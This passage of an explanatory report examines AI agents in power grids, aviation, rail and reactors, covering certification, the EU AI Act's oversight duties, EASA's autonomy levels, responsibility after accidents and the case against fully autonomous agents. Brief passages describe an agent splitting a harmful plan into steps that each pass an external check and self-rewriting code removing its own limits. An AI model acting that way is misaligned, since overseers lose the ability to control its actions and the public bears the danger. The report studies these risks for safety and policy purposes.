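One response is to put the check outside the model. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes letting an agent plan freely but removing its ability to carry out designated high-risk actions. The paper's examples are releasing software and prescribing medicine. In the grid example, the procedure would work as follows.

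1. The agent declares that it wants to disconnect the cross line and receives a unique code for that request.
2. It collects signed confirmations from independent sources. The simulator might confirm that every line stays within its limit, and the maintenance system that no repair crew would be in danger. Each confirmation carries the code and an expiry time.
3. A separate program checks the signatures and applies fixed rules. It refuses the request if anything is missing.
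4. If the rules allow the action, the program carries it out or issues a narrow permit, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

An agent cannot pass this check by making false claims, because it does not hold the keys that sign the confirmations. But a signature proves only who supplied the information. At Fort Totten, the faulty track circuit would have signed a false report that the track was vacant. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this weakness, and also that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check.

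Refusing by default is safe for a software release, which can wait, but on an overloaded grid it may let a line trip. The proposal therefore suits planned switching better than emergencies, for which the plant would still need fast automatic protection.

### Live use, trials and announcements

Some learned agents already control industrial equipment. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning agent adjust valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant formally adopted it in 2023. The agent's task is narrow and involves one piece of equipment, so it is much closer to the tank example than to running a national grid.

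Most uses that electricity companies reported in 2026 are further from the controls. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) describes AI that forecasts demand and helps decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This would seriously hamper any accident investigation, and Spanish plant owners already cannot explain some of the disconnections in the blackout.

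Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to help process requests to connect new power plants. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for similar planning. An error in this work can be costly, but engineers have time to find it before anyone builds or switches anything.

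Software that helps decide which power plants run, and at what output, is closer to live operation. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that the two US utilities put the savings from this use at $20 million. The savings show that the advice was economically useful, but not whether the software or an operator gave the orders.

AI4REALNET's tools were still at the trial stage in 2026. Bessa describes components tested within the project and a plan to combine them in April on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) at the French grid operator RTE. Language-model agents for grid studies are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate them but leaves the experiments for later. It also recommends that a person explicitly approve every critical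 action.

Two government programmes are still at the funding or announcement stage. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Britain has announced Cyber Shield, a plan for AI agents that would find weaknesses in important computer networks and contain attacks on them. CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project* reports that the plan has no timeline or published budget.

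Cyber Shield's agents would defend networks rather than run power plants, but their actions during an attack could still affect how a plant runs. An agent that isolates a suspicious computer may cut operators off from the equipment that computer controls. The designers would therefore need to know which connections a plant can safely lose, and prevent the agents from cutting any others without an operator's approval.

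## Laws and regulators' rules

A company usually has to convince a regulator that an agent is safe before putting it in control of an aircraft, a train or a reactor. Safety certification covers all the equipment in such a system, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned its behaviour. Newer AI laws add duties only for software that meets their definitions of AI, and those definitions exclude most of the automation involved in accidents such as those at Überlingen and Fort Totten.

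### Safety certification

No system is perfectly safe, so certification starts from how much risk people will accept. The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treat a system as safe when that risk is below the tolerable level. Engineers therefore assess how bad each possible failure could be, which determines how rare it must be and how much evidence the regulator expects. For large airliners, the severity classes are roughly as follows.

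| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

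The objectives come from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Many other industries use safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and fly-by-wire controls SIL 4.

Tolerable failure rates work best for parts that break at random. A software error, by contrast, makes the program fail every time the conditions for that error arise, and nobody can measure how often an undiscovered error will occur. Regulators therefore look at how developers built the software. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code.

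At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, a function might be meant to activate only if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the measured angle of attack is above a limit. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions hold and the function activates. In each of the other three, only one condition fails, a different one each time, and the function stays off.

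MCAS had roughly this logic and would probably have passed, because its code did what Boeing had specified. Tracing code to requirements cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong. Even so, certification has a very good record overall. According to a figure the National Academies cite, a person who flew every day at the 2022 fatality risk for airline jets would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

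### Why learned systems strain this method

Engineers cannot trace the numbers inside a neural network, a common kind of learned model, to particular requirements, because nobody wrote those numbers to meet them. EASA (2026) acknowledged in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the whole system to its parts.

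The level A tests also reveal much less about a neural network than about conventional software. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, with few decisions to test, so a handful of inputs may exercise all the code. The tests barely examine the behaviour that matters, which depends on the network's weights.

More testing cannot easily make up for this. A system that fails at a constant rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of running for T hours without failing. Setting that probability to 5% gives λT ≈ 3, so after T hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/T. To show with that confidence that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without one. That is more than 100 times the 28 million hours that the A330 and A340 fleets had flown when the ATSB assessed the Qantas 72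 accident.

EASA's proposed solution is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the evidence from the code to the data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that developers would declare the conditions the AI is built for (its operational design domain), then show that the training data represent those conditions and that the model also works on cases not in that data. The declared domain replaces the missing link between requirements and code.

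This is a reasonable substitute as long as something can detect when the system has left its domain. False data, like those on Qantas 72, can make that difficult.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its strictest requirements for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make the systems accurate and robust, and design them for human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, before these requirements had taken effect.

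#### Safety components

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of where it is used or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

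The amended definition of a safety component includes any part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any part "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

An agent that reroutes power on a grid should qualify as high-risk if a wrong switching decision could black out hospitals, even if the grid operator describes the agent as a way to improve performance. But a recital in the original Act, which explains the law without being a rule itself, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls. An agent that runs the grid fits that description poorly, so its operator would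 have some room to argue that it is not high-risk.

#### The human oversight duty

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the purpose is "to prevent or minimise the risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

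- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The ability to stop the AI suits a train, but an aircraft in flight or a national grid must keep running. Stopping the AI there has to mean handing control to a person or another system that can run the aircraft or grid.

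How regulators check for compliance will matter as much as how the rules are worded. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The 737 MAX would have passed a checklist that included whether pilots could switch off the automatic trim. A simulator experiment in which unprepared crews faced every warning that a failed sensor sets off would probably have shown how hard it was to switch off the trim in time.

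#### Aviation and rail

Aviation and rail already have their own approval systems, so the Act mostly defers to those. Section B of Annex I lists the laws treated this way, including the EU's rail interoperability directive and, for drones, its main aviation regulation. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products under these laws, and Article 14 is not one of them.

Under Article 108 of the EU AI Act, the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, including those in crewed aircraft. Article 106 does the same for rail. "Taken into account" is weaker than "applied", and it leaves regulators room to adapt a requirement that does not suit an aircraft.

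The high-risk duties might not apply at all to a train controller built with machine learning on a European city metro, because the rail directive does not cover metros and Annex III lists road traffic but not railways. Other safety rules would still apply.

#### When the duties apply

The amendments postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| What applies | Date |
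|---|---|
| The instruction to take the requirements into account in aviation and rail rules | July 27, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I | August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 |

The European Union also exempted systems already on the market before the new duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. One unit on the market by then exempts the whole model, so a supplier that sells its first learned grid controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. For learned agents, the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

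### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI by how much of the decision passes from people to the machine. Level 0, which is below the levels in the table, covers AI that analyses information in the background with no link to a decision.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Provides information or suggests an action | Make every decision | Software suggests a diversion airport to the crew |
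| 2: cooperation and human-AI teaming | Chooses and carries out some actions | Supervise, and can override any action | An agent sends routine instructions to aircraft, and a controller can cancel them |
| 3: advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Step in from a distance after an alert, or have no part | A pilotless cargo aircraft chooses where to make an emergency landing |

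Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether a person can actually intervene, so a level 2 agent that acts close to the ground may work like a level 3 agent. EASA recommends that regulators ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. If regulators insist on evidence, the answers could expose many of the assumptions Bainbridge criticised.

On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness. They cover level 1 and 2 AI and follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate this general framework into the rules for specific areas of aviation. That work was still under way in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and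 the 2025 rules had not been adopted.

Level 3 is further from becoming law. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers it for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, and took comments until August 12. Such papers are not binding, but EASA already applies earlier ones to individual projects, according to its *AI Roadmap 2.0*. It does so through special conditions, which are requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover.

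According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would also allow that an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never where its failure could be catastrophic. Regulators used similar reasoning for Garmin's Autoland. A manufacturer could abuse this reasoning, however, by overestimating how many accidents its product prevents.

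### The FAA and the NRC

The FAA has a plan for AI but no comparable set of proposed rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA can test and approve a fixed system, but one that keeps changing may soon differ from the version the agency tested.

The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on existing rules and industry standards where possible. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it.

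EASA's levels depend mainly on what people do, while the FAA's distinction depends on whether the machine changes. Regulators need both criteria, because a network that never changes can still be dangerous if it has full authority over an aircraft, and an advisory system that keeps learning can gradually get worse without anyone approving the change.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also concentrated on preparing for applications. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, from AI that informs people to AI that operates without them. As of 2025, the NRC had not published a separate licensing rule for AI. A plant owner who wanted to use AI in a safety system would have to meet the ordinary requirements for quality, independence and protection against shared faults. These would be hard to meet with a learned system, for the reasons above.

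US rules also allow only licensed operators, and trainees under their direction, to manipulate a reactor's controls. Reactors already have automatic controllers, so the rule does not ban AI, but it is unclear how the NRC would treat an agent that chose the power level by itself.

In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They regard existing nuclear safety principles as a good starting point and expect closer scrutiny where AI has more autonomy or its failure would do more harm. This approach leaves plants free to use AI for office work and maintenance but makes it very difficult to put AI in charge of reactor protection. Plants lose little by keeping AI out of that role, because fixed-rule reactor trips work well.

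### Montana's shutdown duty

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing. One section covers critical infrastructure that AI fully or partly controls, but the legislature weakened that section considerably before passing the bill.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Operators must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No such duty |
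| Fallback | Operators must have a tested plan for running the facility without the AI, and review it every year | No such duty |
| Risk policy | Part of the duty to have a fallback | Operators must write a reasonable policy that considers a recognised AI risk framework |
| Timing | No stated point | "after deploying the system" |
| Federal plans | No provision | A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough |

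The enacted text no longer includes the shutdown duty. An operator can put AI in control of a power plant before writing the policy. The section sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty.

Even this duty may cover few control systems. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Other US laws use the term for decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan or a job. A plant owner could argue that opening a valve is therefore not a consequential decision, although that reading would leave the section with almost nothing to regulate.

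Under the bill as introduced in the Montana Legislature, operators had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and have a tested way to keep operating without the AI. These requirements already addressed one reason for changing the bill, which was that suddenly shutting off an agent can be dangerous when the equipment has to keep running. The tested fallback was the most useful part of the section. Ethiopian Airlines 302 showed why it mattered, because the crew's fallback, the hand wheel, failed them.

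### Would the AI Act have covered MCAS?

The AI Act defines AI as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its recitals exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". MCAS almost certainly falls outside the definition because Boeing's engineers set its every limit and movement. The same is true of Metro's track circuits, the NATS flight-plan software and the devices that disconnected Spain's power plants. Montana's definition is narrower and covers only systems based on machine learning.

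The EU definition covers more than learned systems. The 2026 amendments include a data rule for AI that involves no model training, and they list expert systems and "search and optimisation" among AI technologies. EASA likewise distinguishes software in which people wrote every rule from software that draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge.

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a harder case because people wrote its model but a computer worked out the individual instructions. Lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

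The argument for this boundary is that ordinary safety law already covers fixed-rule software, while the AI Act deals with problems specific to AI, including the unpredictable behaviour, bias and poor robustness listed in the 2026 amendments. That is a fair reason not to certify simple devices such as thermostats as AI. But the most dangerous features of MCAS were its reliance on one sensor, its authority over the stabiliser and its absence from the pilots' manuals, and a learned function could have all three. A rule aimed at such features would apply to both fixed-rule and learned software. One example is the ALERT Act's proposal to consider requiring two independent data sources for some collision-avoidance instructions.

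If Article 14 had applied to MCAS, its most useful requirement would have been that people understand the system. The Lion Air 610 crew had about nine minutes between the first activation and the crash, enough time for knowledge of MCAS to make a difference. The Ethiopian 302 pilots already had that knowledge, but they needed an override that left them able to trim the aircraft.

### Human approval when there are only seconds

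Oversight during the event would not have helped Qantas 72, where the false nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. In Spain, the disconnections that led to the collapse took 21 seconds, so an operator who needed 20 seconds to approve each one would have dealt with only one plant. The main objection to mandatory human approval is that it can delay protection until it is useless. A reactor that waited for permission to drop its control rods would be more dangerous than one that tripped needlessly.

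The objection is correct, but Article 14 does not require approval for each action of a grid or plant controller. It requires a design that people can oversee, with measures suited to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The paper would allow it for jobs such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, if built-in safeguards make it safe, but would require human approval for slower decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service. European reactor standards go further by requiring 30 minutes without reliance on operators.

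According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft would allow "delegated oversight" for aircraft that nobody is supervising in real time. An independent system would replace the human supervisor and intervene when necessary, much like the runtime monitors that can take control from an unverified agent. Delegated oversight is a questionable reading of Article 14, which refers to oversight by natural persons, but EASA has some freedom because aviation rules only have to take that article into account.

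People would still set the monitor's limits, give it its own sensors, test it and review its actions. This is probably the most useful work they can do when an emergency lasts two seconds.

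## Who is responsible when nobody gave the order

After an accident, people want to know who is to blame, who has to pay and who owes an explanation. When an agent starts by itself, the person nearest to it may have given no order, but somebody made a decision earlier. Patrick Lin, who studies the ethics of technology, noted in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions". An engineer who writes a rule for swerving may cause the same injury as a driver who swerves by reflex, but the engineer had months to think about it.

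### Three accounts of responsibility

#### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, decide freely and have alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so control, and with it responsibility, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. A person who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

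A machine that keeps learning in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The operator did not command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lifts had changed their own program since installation. Its makers cannot remove every error in advance because such a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, and that society must either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

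The argument does not apply to most of the agents in aircraft, trains and power plants. Matthias holds that errors in conventional code are always the programmer's, and that people can rightly hold the programmer responsible. The point about manuals also gives a clear answer for Lion Air 610. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, so control of it never passed to the pilots, and responsibility stayed with Boeing. A neural network that stops changing after training is a harder case, but developers can at least test the same version that will run the plant.

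The main reply to Matthias is that somebody controls the choice to install an unpredictable machine. A grid company that lets a learning agent switch lines without an independent check can foresee that the agent will make mistakes, even if it can't foresee which ones. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift maker might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Reactor trips and railway interlockings do have a safe alternative, because fixed rules already work well there. An owner who replaced those rules with a learning agent would be responsible for that choice. The law can also make an owner compensate victims without proof of fault, but that would not settle who deserves blame.

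#### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different failure, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish uses Air France 447 to show how certification can produce this result. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. The autopilot on that flight disconnected as its designers intended. No certificate covered how a sudden handover would affect pilots who seldom flew by hand, so by those standards only the crew could have failed. A US rule also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation, however much of the flying the computers do.

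Elish notes that the idea concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, and that it does not fit every accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the fault apart from patients' reports of pain, and the story became public only after long inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame when an accident is sudden and highly publicised.

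In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled while the software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

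Operators with limited control can still be held partly responsible. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the cooling, and Elish accepts that this made the accident worse. If investigators excused every operator, other crews would learn less from accidents. But this justifies blaming operators only for their own share. They may also be blamed as much for wrongly overriding a machine as for wrongly trusting it.

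#### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven build on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of control, as Matthias does, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that people can control a machine without giving it an order at the moment it acts, if its design meets two conditions.

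- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its conduct leads back to at least one person, in its design or operation, who understood what it could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for the effects.

Auto-GCAS meets both conditions fairly well, because test pilots helped set the moment at which it takes over. MCAS failed the tracking condition because it kept lowering the nose when everyone involved had good reason to climb. It also fell short on tracing, because Boeing's engineers understood the function but the pilots who were supposed to stop it did not.

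The main difficulty with the account is deciding whose reasons should count. In the Iberian blackout, a device that disconnected a solar plant tracked its owner's reasons but not those of everyone else on the grid. A company could also satisfy tracing on paper by having a manager sign for a system they have no power to change. Misplaced blame would then fall on the manager instead of the pilot. Tracking and tracing are therefore more useful for judging a design beforehand than for dividing blame among several people afterwards.

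### After Überlingen

Peter Nielsen, the controller on duty during the Überlingen collision, was the nearest human in Elish's sense. He had given the order to descend, but he was working alone at two workstations with several safeguards switched off. Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died in the collision and who said he had wanted an apology, stabbed Nielsen to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich on February 24, 2004.

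The official investigation report appeared three months later. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, then accepted responsibility for its errors and asked the families for forgiveness. In 2005, a Swiss court sentenced Kaloyev to eight years in prison. A higher court shortened the sentence, and he went free in 2007.

In September 2007, a court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. The court had looked beyond the person closest to the accident to the people who organised the work. The verdict is evidence against the idea that courts always follow the public's first impression, but it came three and a half years after Nielsen's death.

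The courts never fully resolved who should pay. In 2006, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to Bashkirian Airlines, reasoning that Germany remained responsible for controlling its own airspace. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court could rule.

### After the 737 MAX

US prosecutors charged one person over the 737 MAX, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, Mark Forkner. He had dealt with the FAA about pilot training, and prosecutors accused him of deceiving the agency about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much more powerful MCAS had become. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

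In January 2021, before Forkner's acquittal, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees, including Forkner, had intentionally misled the FAA. Boeing admitted responsibility for these acts in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case while the company meets certain conditions. The admission and the acquittal are legally compatible because a jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, while a company may admit to something to avoid a trial.

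#### How the criminal case ended

The agreement broke down in May 2024. Boeing had failed to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the U.S. Department of Justice's timeline of the case. The company agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for payments and commitments worth about $1.1 billion, and asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

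O'Connor did so on November 6, 2025, with evident reluctance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he found the objections of victims' families compelling, but that earlier rulings did not let him refuse just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. He also found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on March 31 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that any dispute over the 2021 agreement became moot once Boeing broke it, that the department had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

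That agreement created a fund of $444.5 million, in addition to $500 million from 2021. Payments from the new fund were about to begin on September 1, 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). Each victim's estate receives an equal share of about $1.28 million.

#### What was decided and what was only settled

Most families settled their civil claims on undisclosed terms. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports two jury awards over the Ethiopian crash, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August.

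| Issue | Outcome | Decided or settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Forkner was guilty of fraud | Acquitted in March 2022 | Decided by a jury |
| Whether the families were victims of Boeing's conspiracy | Recognised as crime victims in October 2022 | Decided by a judge |
| Whether Boeing was guilty as charged | Acts admitted in 2021, with no trial or conviction | Settled |
| Whether the charge could be dropped | Dismissed in November 2025, with appeals refused in 2026 | Decided, but without a ruling that the deal was good for the public |
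| How much Boeing owed the families | Mostly private agreements, with some jury awards | Mostly settled |
| Who was to blame for the design of MCAS | Outside the criminal charge | Neither |

The last row matters most to anyone who builds such agents. The charge concerned what Boeing's employees told a regulator. No US criminal trial examined the decisions to rely on one sensor and to quadruple the stabiliser's movement, or the rating that made both seem acceptable.

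Matthias's theory does not explain this result, because MCAS did not learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a more ordinary difficulty, that complex technology spreads tasks over so many people and devices that it is hard to identify who is responsible. Elish's account fits better in places. Forkner's defence was, in effect, that prosecutors had made him a crumple zone for the company. The appeal judges, in a brief summary of the facts, also attributed the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That wording does not blame the pilots, but it omits the false sensor readings and MCAS's repeated activation.

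### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Responsibility is hard to establish even for fixed-rule software, and one response is to limit how much control people give machines. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents built on machine-learned models by how much of their own operation they control. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model selects tools, and higher still it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues call this level "fully autonomous".

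Their argument has three steps.

1. Each level gives up more human control.
2. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control, because errors build on each other and the agent can act in ways its developers never anticipated.
3. Semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and full autonomy adds no clear benefit.

In 1980, a false warning showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

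The best counterargument is that people also die when automated systems are denied the authority to act. Auto-GCAS has saved pilots who were unconscious and could not have approved anything. Elish, who criticizes how people assign blame for automation, agrees that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer.

The disagreement depends partly on how often human approval would come too late, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent acting alone prevents 20 deaths and causes two, for a net gain of 18 lives. A human who had to approve each action would catch both fatal mistakes, but approval would come too late for 10 of the 20 people. The net gain would then be 10 lives, eight fewer than without approval. If approval came too late for only one of the 20, the net gain would be 19 lives, one more than without approval.

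Each side therefore needs premises that it has to prove for a particular system.

| Position | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Keep a human in control | The human has the time, information and practice to catch mistakes. Fixed limits outside the agent could not do this equally well. A less autonomous agent would bring most of the same benefits. |
| Give the agent authority | Waiting for a human would cost more lives than the human's checks save. Engineers know how often the agent errs in the conditions where it will work. The agent cannot extend its own authority. |

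The missile warning supports human control because a mistaken launch would have been catastrophic and people had time to compare sources. When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, the pilot has little time to check anything, and a mistaken automatic pull-up would usually do far less harm.

The counterargument refutes the general claim that risk always grows as people give up control, but not Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion. Auto-GCAS runs fixed code, does one thing and has an off switch, so it is far from fully autonomous by their definition. If an agent can rewrite its own code, the case for giving it authority is weaker, because tests of one version prove little about the next and the new code might remove the agent's limits. No task in a cockpit or control room has yet been shown to need such an agent, so their conclusion is sound for this kind of work.

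However, their scale is a poor guide to danger in other respects, because it measures how far a model controls a program but not what the program can move. MCAS contained no learned model, yet it contributed to 346 deaths.

### Four ethical questions

An agent can prevent more deaths than it causes and still wrong somebody. Whether it does depends on the answers to four separate questions: were the affected people told, could they refuse, was the risk fairly distributed, and can someone explain and repair the harm?

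#### Were they told?

Passengers could do little with a description of every function on an aircraft, so pilots and regulators have to know about those functions on their behalf. On the 737 MAX, the pilots did not know about MCAS, and Boeing admitted that employees had misled the FAA. Deceiving a regulator is serious because it deprives passengers of the only people in a position to object for them.

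People also need to know what a change means for their own work. The memo to Zurich's controllers before the Überlingen collision did not mention that they would lose their visual conflict warning.

#### Could they refuse?

A fighter pilot can switch off Auto-GCAS, but airline passengers cannot switch off an aircraft's automatic systems, and a household in Spain cannot choose the protection settings of distant solar plants. When people cannot refuse a risk, their consent cannot justify it, so it has to be justified by evidence of safety and approval from a regulator who answers to the public.

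The families of the dead similarly lacked a choice in the criminal case. They could turn down a private settlement, and some did, but they could not veto the agreement not to prosecute. They were divided over that agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that about 30 families wanted the judge to appoint a special prosecutor, while the government said the families of 110 victims either supported a resolution before trial or did not oppose the agreement.

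#### Was the risk fairly distributed?

Auto-GCAS is fair in that the pilot who risks a needless pull-up is also the one a necessary pull-up would save. Stall protection on an airliner is similarly fair, because everyone aboard shares both its protection and the danger of a false activation. MCAS was much less fair, because it helped airlines save on training and helped Boeing sell aircraft, while passengers and crews bore the danger of a false activation.

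Counting only the total number of lives saved can hide this kind of unfairness. Lin gives the example of a self-driving car programmed to swerve towards larger vehicles in an emergency. The rule might reduce injuries overall, but it would systematically put people in larger vehicles at greater risk, including some who bought a large car only because they have a large family.

#### Can someone explain and repair the harm?

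Money can repair part of a loss, but a confidential settlement leaves the public without an account of what happened. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on Ethiopian 302, took her claim to a jury because she did not want to accept money directly from Boeing, according to her lawyer. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels* that at the trial she heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time. She was then awarded $29 million. Kaloyev had also wanted someone to acknowledge the wrong.

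Repair also means preventing the same harm to others, which requires a technical explanation. Investigators could explain MCAS because they had the flight recordings and engineers could read its logic. With a learned agent, records of what it measured, what it did and which version was running matter more. The Spanish plant owners who had no fault recordings can still pay compensation if a court orders it, but they cannot explain to the public what happened.
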